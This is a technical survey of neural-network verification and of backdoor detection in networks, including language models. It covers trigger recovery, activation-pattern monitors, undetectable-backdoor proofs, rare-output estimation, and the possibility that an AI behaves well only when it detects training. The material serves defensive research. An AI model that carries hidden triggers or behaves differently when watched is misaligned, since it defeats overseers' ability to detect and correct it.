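A verifier that needs proofs can replace a smooth activation with a piecewise-linear one, because case splitting works for any function made of straight pieces. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) extends the star-set method to several such functions. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of zeroing them, needs two cases. Hard tanh and hard sigmoid, which are flat at both ends, need three. The analysis is exact for a network trained with these functions.

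Replacing SiLU with straight pieces changes the network, so the proof has to allow for the error. If we draw straight lines between points on the SiLU curve spaced h apart along the input axis, the lines are never more than h²/16 from the curve. Pieces of width 0.4 therefore keep the error within 0.01, and 40 of them cover pre-activations from −8 to 8. A plain ReLU has only two pieces, but it can differ from SiLU by up to 0.28.

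To keep the proof valid for the original network, the verifier can add an unknown error between −0.01 and 0.01 to every neuron's output, so that the straight pieces plus this error cover the SiLU's true output. However, ten neurons with 40 pieces each have about 10¹⁶ combinations, compared with at most 1,024 patterns for ten ReLUs. The error can also grow from layer to layer. A neuron in the next layer with 100 incoming weights of 0.1 could be off by 0.1 before its own activation adds more.

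### Branch and bound without exact leaves

Shi and colleagues' GenBaB chooses its pieces during the search. It is part of alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2023 and 2024. GenBaB bounds each nonlinear function between two linear ones. It can split the range of any input to such a function at a chosen point, whereas a ReLU-only method splits just ReLU inputs at zero. For a product, it can split the range of either factor.

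Suppose a pre-activation lies between −1 and 1. For a ReLU, the upper line of the triangle relaxation is up to 0.5 too high, and one split at zero removes the error. For SiLU, the corresponding line is up to 0.23 too high, and a split at zero reduces this to 0.05. Each further halving of the interval cuts the error to roughly a quarter but never to zero. Splitting therefore never reduces a SiLU network to a single affine function on any branch, which is how the search ends on a ReLU network. If the true worst case lies exactly at the limit set by the property, the search may go on forever.

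GenBaB also has to choose where to split, since zero is no longer the obvious point. Before the search, it computes good split points for many possible input ranges of each function and stores them in a table. It chooses each point to minimize the area between the upper and lower bounding lines on both sides of the split. Building the table took 82 seconds for a network with GeLU, a smooth activation similar to SiLU, and about 12 minutes for a Transformer.

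Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value and a 300-second limit. They first removed queries that simple bounds could prove or for which an attack found a counterexample.

| Network | Queries | Proved without splitting | Proved by splitting ReLUs only | Proved by GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine activation, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 4 | no ReLUs | 60 |
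| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 44 | no ReLUs | 82 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 27 | no ReLUs | 39 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting smooth activations clearly helps, though less on the wider GeLU network. On the Transformers, nearly all the improvement came from splitting ReLUs, and splitting the products, exponentials and other functions added only one or two proofs per model. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) still describes case splitting as typical of piecewise-linear neurons, with GenBaB as the exception.

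### Tighter bounds for attention

Better bounds reduce the need to split at all. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds on the products in the attention scores by adding ReLUs that the model does not contain. If a query entry q and a key entry k both lie between −1 and 1, two planes lie above their product:

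A = q − k + 1 and B = k − q + 1.

At q = 0.5 and k = −0.5 the product is −0.25, while A is 2 and B is 0. If q and k swap values, A is 0 and B is 2. The lower of the two planes is the better bound everywhere, and it equals

min(A, B) = A − max(0, A − B).

This expression contains a ReLU, so the verifier can use standard ReLU relaxations, including adjustable slopes, to choose the best mixture of A and B. An earlier method always used A.

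Liu and colleagues tested this on classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. They measured how far one word's vector could move while the label provably stayed the same. On models with one layer, the new bounds made little difference. On models with six layers, they proved distances up to 3.6 times as large as those from the earlier method, and on TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, up to about 2.7 times as large. All the models used ReLU activations and a simplified form of normalization. The phases of the added ReLUs only record which of two bounds is tighter, so they don't describe the model's behaviour.

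For softmax, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one subproblem exactly. Suppose the verifier knows a range for each of the K scores in a row and wants the lowest possible value of

c₁a₁ + … + cₖaₖ,

where the a's are the softmax weights and the c's are constants. If all scores but one stay fixed, this expression only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases. The minimum therefore occurs with every score at one end of its range. That leaves 2ᴷ combinations, much like the phases of K ReLUs. But the lowest value always comes from giving high scores to the positions with the smallest c's and low scores to the rest, so after sorting the c's only K + 1 combinations remain.

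With three scores between −1 and 1 and c = (0, 1, 2), the four candidates are:

| Scores set to 1 | Value of the sum |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| First | 0.32 |
| First and second | 0.60 |
| All | 1.00 |

The minimum is 0.32. For 128 tokens, the method compares 129 candidates instead of about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

In experiments on telling handwritten 0s from 1s, with 16 tokens and pixel changes of up to 0.03, this raised the share of proved images from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can do better from the score ranges alone. The remaining loss comes from treating the scores as independent, although they all come from the same input. Their models had a single attention block, and they report that exact methods do not scale to ordinary softmax attention. Sparsemax, a piecewise-linear replacement for softmax,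 has an exact encoding, although the scores are still products.

### Belonging partly to a region

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, keep the idea of regions but let an input belong to several at once. A ReLU chooses the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z. Instead of choosing, suppose we give each function a probability proportional to its exponential. The function z then has probability

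eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and the average of 0 and z under these probabilities is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is exactly SiLU. A SiLU with pre-activation 0.1 is therefore 52.5% on, and one with pre-activation 10 is 99.995% on. Softmax comes from the same step, as the soft version of picking the largest of several scores.

Balestriero and Baraniuk also define a parameter β that sets where the function lies between the extremes. The function approaches a ReLU as β approaches 1 and the straight line z/2 as β approaches 0. At β = ½ it is SiLU, and the functions in between belong to the swish family.

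This gives smooth networks a graded activation pattern, which could help describe what a network does on one input. It does not help a solver much, because every input belongs to some extent to all 2ᴺ patterns of a layer with N neurons, so a search cannot discard any of them as infeasible. Also, averaging over the patterns gives the correct result for only one layer, because the next layer's probabilities depend nonlinearly on the average.

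### Discrete choices in current language models

The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their activation functions, but open models commonly use SwiGLU, which multiplies the SiLU of one linear function of the input by another linear function. SwiGLU presents both difficulties, since it has no corner and contains a product. Even with a ReLU in place of the SiLU, an active neuron would compute a quadratic function. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) is an attempt to refine SwiGLU.

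NVIDIA made a different choice in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a language model with 31.6 billion parameters. Its expert layers use squared ReLU, max(0, z)², which returns 0, 0.01 and 100 for pre-activations of −0.1, 0.1 and 10. Inactive neurons again output exactly zero, so an analysis can remove them as in an ordinary ReLU network. But active neurons return z², so each such layer can double the degree of the polynomial, which could exceed eight million after 23 layers. The model's other layers, including attention, add functions that are not polynomials.

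Mixture-of-experts layers are a clearer source of discrete paths. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts have no effect on that token, so the choice is a real branch, unlike the row maximum in softmax. In Nemotron 3 Nano, the router picks 6 of 128 experts, which allows about 5.4 billion combinations in one layer. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) counts 23 such layers in the model, so a token has up to about 10²²⁴ possible routes. In the larger model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the router picks 22 of 512 experts, which allows about 2 × 10³⁸ combinations per layer. Nobody has established how many of these routes are feasible.

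Routes are more like program paths than activation patterns are, in that the layer's output generally jumps where one route changes to another, whereas it is continuous across the border between two activation regions. If experts a and b tie for the last selected place, a tiny change in the input swaps one for the other, and the output changes by the difference between their outputs times the weight the router gives them. A relaxation that covers both experts therefore stays loose however narrow the input range becomes.

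*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by DeepSeek-AI, describes two further kinds of discrete choice. In the first few layers, a fixed hash function of the token's ID picks the experts. A tester who knows the text therefore knows that part of the route, and needs no solver to find a text that takes a given route there. Some attention layers also select a limited number of compressed entries from the earlier text and ignore most of the others, which adds another branch that depends on the input.

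The largest DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so fixing the route lets an analyst ignore about 97% of them. The remaining parameters include attention layers, so the function along a single route is still not affine. The condition for taking the route is not linear in the input either, because every router after the first attention layer receives values that attention has transformed.

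## Rarely taken paths and hidden triggered behaviour

A logic bomb is code that stays idle until some condition holds, such as a particular date, and then does harm. Tests almost never satisfy the condition, so the program looks harmless. Symbolic execution can expose the bomb by solving for the condition. The same approach would work for neural networks if hidden behaviour occurred under activation patterns that ordinary inputs never produce. However, hidden behaviour only sometimes occurs under such patterns, and ordinary inputs constantly produce new patterns too.

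### Solving for the trigger in a program

Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, built MineSweeper, a concolic tool for analysing malicious programs. Their main example reads the computer's clock and checks the day, hour, month and minute in four nested if-statements. It attacks a website only at 10:06 on 9 November. A test at a random minute of the year has one chance in 525,600 of setting off the attack, but symbolic execution has only five paths to explore. On four of them one of the tests fails. The path condition of the fifth is

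day = 9 and hour = 10 and month = 11 and minute = 6,

which a solver satisfies immediately.

The analyst chooses inputs that might contain the trigger, such as the clock, window titles or network messages. MineSweeper makes these symbolic and keeps everything else concrete. In the experiments, it ran less than 0.006% of instructions symbolically.

| Program | Type | Branches that depend on the chosen inputs | Analysis time |
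|---|---|---|---|
| NetSky | Email worm | 6 | 9 minutes |
| MyDoom | Email worm | 11 | 28 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger | Keystroke recorder | 2 | 2 minutes |
| TFN | Tool for flooding websites | 14 | 21 minutes |

The tool found that NetSky's attack starts on 26 February 2004 between 6 and 9 in the morning. The keylogger was quick to analyse only after Brumley and colleagues replaced a text-search function with a summary of its behaviour, because the engine had been forking on one character comparison after another.

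A hash function in a branch condition can stop the solver from finding an input that takes the branch. Suppose the condition is SHA1(x) = y. SHA-1 turns any input into 160 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it, so the engine can write down the path condition but the solver cannot find x. MineSweeper's designers suggest running the code behind the branch anyway, which shows the analyst what that code would do but not whether any input reaches it. They also point out that no tool can find every trigger in every program, because the general problem is undecidable.

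### The corresponding claim for networks

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. On clean inputs, which lack the trigger, the network works normally. A defence that looks for unusual activation patterns relies on three assumptions:

- Triggered inputs switch on neurons, or combinations of neurons, that clean inputs do not.
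- Clean inputs rarely produce new patterns, so a new pattern is a useful warning.
- The defender can find a triggered input, or recognize one when it arrives, with a feasible amount of computation.

An unusual activation pattern is harder to interpret than an unusual program path. An analyst who forces a worm down a hidden path can watch it attack a website. A classifier returns an ordinary label whatever the pattern, so the analyst still has to work out whether the label is wrong.

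### Neurons that clean inputs leave inactive

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested whether removing neurons that have low activation on clean data also removes a backdoor. They ran clean inputs through three backdoored networks and recorded the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then deleted neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs fell by more than 4%.

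| Network | Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | A noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | A sticky note | 98% | 35% |

In these networks, triggered inputs relied on neurons that clean inputs hardly activated. But attack success fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, and many of the neurons removed earlier were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. A neuron that is hardly active on clean inputs is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, even when the backdoor uses such neurons.

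Liu and colleagues also showed that clean and triggered inputs can activate the same neurons, in which case pruning alone fails. They therefore followed pruning with fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. In the best case, this reduced attack success to 0% and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4%. A trigger also need not change any phase, since DeepCheck's attacks, described earlier, changed the label of an image without leaving its activation region.

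A more recent defence looks at how much each input feature contributes instead of which neurons are on. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a ReLU network with 121 inputs and about 10,500 weights that classifies network traffic as benign or malicious. For each input, the method multiplies every feature's coefficient by its value, as in DeepCheck's *coi* ranking, and groups inputs with similar results. Triggered inputs should form their own cluster because the same feature dominates all of them. An analyst inspects the suspicious cluster, and the method then deletes weights that connect the trigger feature to the first hidden layer along paths typical of triggered inputs. This eliminated the backdoor without degrading results on normal traffic. However, the data must already contain the trigger, though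 1% of the samples was enough in these experiments.

### Almost every image has a new pattern

A new path stands out in a program if thousands of earlier runs followed a few familiar ones. To see whether networks behave like this, He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured how often images share a complete activation pattern. If n images produce m different patterns, their redundancy ratio is

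(n − m)/n.

A ratio of 0 means that every image has its own pattern. For sufficiently large networks trained on MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, the ratio was close to 0 on both training and test images. Since tens of thousands of images almost never share a pattern, a new clean image will almost certainly have a new one, and a monitor that warned about every new pattern would warn about nearly every image.

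On small networks trained on MNIST, by contrast, random noise had a redundancy ratio above 0.8, meaning fewer than one pattern for every five inputs. He and colleagues suggest that training shrinks the activation regions near the data and leaves distant ones large, and their measurements of region size support this. A detector based on whole patterns would therefore score realistic images as more unusual than noise.

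The distance between activation patterns is more informative than whether they match exactly. A nearest-neighbour method using only the activation patterns of five convolutional networks classified MNIST images with 98.59% to 99.49% accuracy, so images of the same digit have similar patterns, though rarely identical ones.

### Monitoring selected neurons

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) presents a monitor based on this kind of similarity. For each class, the monitor stores the activation patterns that all correctly classified training images produce in a single ReLU layer near the output. It gives a warning if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than γ neurons.

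The MNIST monitor covered a layer of 40 neurons. With γ = 2, each stored pattern represents itself and every pattern that differs from it in one or two neurons, which is 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 of the 2⁴⁰ possible patterns. For traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop-sign class and only the quarter of an 84-neuron layer with the most influence on the output.

The false-alarm and detection columns below follow from the rates they report.

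| Task | γ | Images with a warning | Warnings that are real errors | False alarms, as a share of all images | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 6.84% | 69% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 1.57% | 37% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 0.41% | 16% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 29.59% | not reported |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% | 12.08% | not reported |
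| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 4.17% | not reported |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 2.08% | not reported |

On MNIST, the monitor misses most errors at the setting with few false alarms. The stop-sign monitor did better. Raising γ from 0 to 3 removed 93% of its false alarms but only a quarter of its correct warnings. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also covers monitors that store each neuron's lowest and highest value on the training data instead of its phase.

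These experiments concern ordinary misclassifications, and triggers may be harder to catch. Layers near the output largely reflect the predicted class, so a triggered image's activations there could resemble those of a normal member of the wrong class. Triggers may also be far rarer than ordinary errors. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a trigger, and a monitor catches every trigger but also raises false alarms on 0.41% of images. In a million images, it would give 100 correct warnings and about 4,100 false ones.

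### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

One theorem shows that if secure digital signatures exist, every classifier has a backdoored version such that no efficient algorithm limited to submitting inputs and reading outputs can find an input on which the two differ. The backdoor works like the hash condition that defeats MineSweeper.

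Two further theorems cover defenders who have the weights and the training data. They apply to particular methods of training on random features, when the trainer controls the random numbers. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. The proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a fully connected group of points hidden in a random graph.

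The ReLU theorem implies that no efficient statistical test on activation patterns can detect the backdoors it covers, because anyone with the weights can compute the patterns of many clean inputs. The theorem does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and it does not cover deep networks trained in the usual way. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to neutralize a backdoor without detecting it, by evaluating the network on noisy versions of each input. This requires a known limit on how much the trigger changes an input.

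### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender may have an easier task if the suspicious input is available. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that labels each input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
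4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look identical.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The strategy is to relearn the function several times from its outputs on random inputs, then check whether most of the relearned versions agree with it on the suspicious input.

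If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class, this defence is efficient too. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscation hides which of two equivalent circuits was obfuscated. ReLU networks can simulate Boolean circuits with little increase in size, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for all ReLU networks.

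### When a rare path does reveal a trigger

For decision trees, the defender can check how long the path is. If the inputs are random bit strings and each node tests one bit, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. In a tree with s leaves, the chance that a random input ends at depth k or deeper is at most s·2⁻ᵏ. With 1,000 leaves and k = 30, this is less than one in a million.

The trigger is random, so it probably ends at a shallow leaf of the original tree. Let its depth be k₁ in the original tree and k₂ in the backdoored one. All inputs that reach both of these leaves get different labels from the two trees, and they make up at least 2^−(k₁+k₂) of all inputs. The trees may differ on at most a fraction ε, so

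k₁ + k₂ ≥ log₂(1/ε).

If ε is tiny and k₁ is small, k₂ must be large, so the defender can reject any input that ends at an unusually deep leaf. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

The same test does not work for activation patterns. Every path through a ReLU network has one branch condition per neuron, so path length cannot distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. The rarity of the whole pattern cannot either, because clean images have rare patterns too.

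Checking small parts of a pattern can also fail. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of two Boolean formulas that differ on only one of their 2ⁿ possible inputs. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula still receives each combination of its input values with probability at least 1/8, so no single gate behaves unusually on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is true for only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs. A defence may therefore have to simplify the computation before checking for rare events.

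### Triggers learned from labels

The way a backdoor gets into a model also affects what a defender can do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training procedure then learns to recognize the trigger from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate recognizer. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to plant a trigger condition that is too hard to learn from labelled examples. This does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose theorems cover other ways of planting a backdoor.

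Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three published types of trigger. The table shows how accurately the backdoored models and the defender's models separated triggered inputs from clean ones.

| Type of trigger | Backdoored model | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

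The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples, but collecting them can be difficult. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of words or phrases that all had to appear together. The defender gathered examples with an existing tool that searches for text likely to set off the backdoor. When the trigger had one or two phrases, this worked as well as having correct labels from the start. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

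### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A defender without any triggered inputs can still try to estimate how likely the unwanted output is. If its probability is one in a billion, random sampling needs about a billion runs to produce it once. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need far fewer. They tested methods for estimating the probability that a given token would get the highest score, using Transformers with one, two and four layers and eight ways of generating random text. They chose tokens whose true probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples, and allowed each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

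Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which the rare output is more common than in the original distribution p. It then weights each success by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change. Suppose an output requires two particular tokens, each with a probability of 1/1,000, so its true probability is 10⁻⁶. If q raises each token's probability to ½, a quarter of the samples succeed. Each success has a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the average over all samples is 10⁻⁶, the true probability. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find a suitable q.

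Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a target token without finding an input that produces it. One version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final internal vector for each sample into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every other, turning 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial vectors that would produce the target token. It is accurate only if the two parts are close to independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

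They scored an estimate q̂ of a true probability p by

p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the measure penalizes underestimating a risk more than overestimating it. Both types of method did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

However, importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, so it can fail on a hash, as a solver does. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. This is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation despite its weaker results.

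Part of their motivation is the possibility that an AI system behaves well only when it detects signs of being in training. Looking for such behaviour would require an input distribution that gives some probability to every situation the system might meet after release. Their experiments covered only inputs made of independently chosen tokens, and single-token outputs.

Later work extends these methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into more common steps. If one in ten of the inputs that reach each level of a score also reaches the next, nine levels are enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how often whole completions have extreme properties, at probabilities orders of magnitude below what direct sampling can measure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*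 (2026) fixes the prompt and looks for rare responses, so it addresses unlucky sampling rather than hidden triggers in the input.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates a feedforward network's average output from its weights. In principle, training against such estimates could suppress a rare behaviour that never appeared in the data. But the method has good guarantees only for networks with random initial weights, and backdoors occur in trained networks.

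### Triggers in language models

Researchers have also traced how triggers work inside language models, with mixed results on whether triggers have their own components. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models in the Gaperon family, in which a harmless trigger planted during pre-training switches the output language. They compared the ten attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in encoding the output language. The two groups shared three to six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either group. The trigger therefore reuses components that are active on clean text, which is a problem for methods that look for dormant components.

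*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found more separation in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of layers combine the nine trigger tokens into a signal. The signal travels in directions that the model's normal language processing does not use, and the last layer converts it into French. The same heads can still serve both kinds of processing, because one head can write to many directions. A defender who checked only which components are active could therefore miss the signal.

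Several studies look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal values as a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off the features found in attention and feedforward layers rarely stopped the change of language, so a feature can reliably indicate a trigger without helping to cause the behaviour. Features in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, gave more control.

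It is unclear how far such alarms transfer between backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that several backdoors share features, and uses ten features from one backdoor to build a classifier for others. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) finds more variety. It sorts features into four types by how they respond to clean and triggered inputs in clean and poisoned models. For attacks that leave the training labels correct, the most common type makes up only 45.9% of the important features.

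All these methods were developed with known triggers. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to recover an unknown trigger by prompting the model to reproduce memorized poisoned training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner also works mainly on fixed triggers and has no formal guarantee.

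Its reliance on memorized examples is a weakness when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the trigger.
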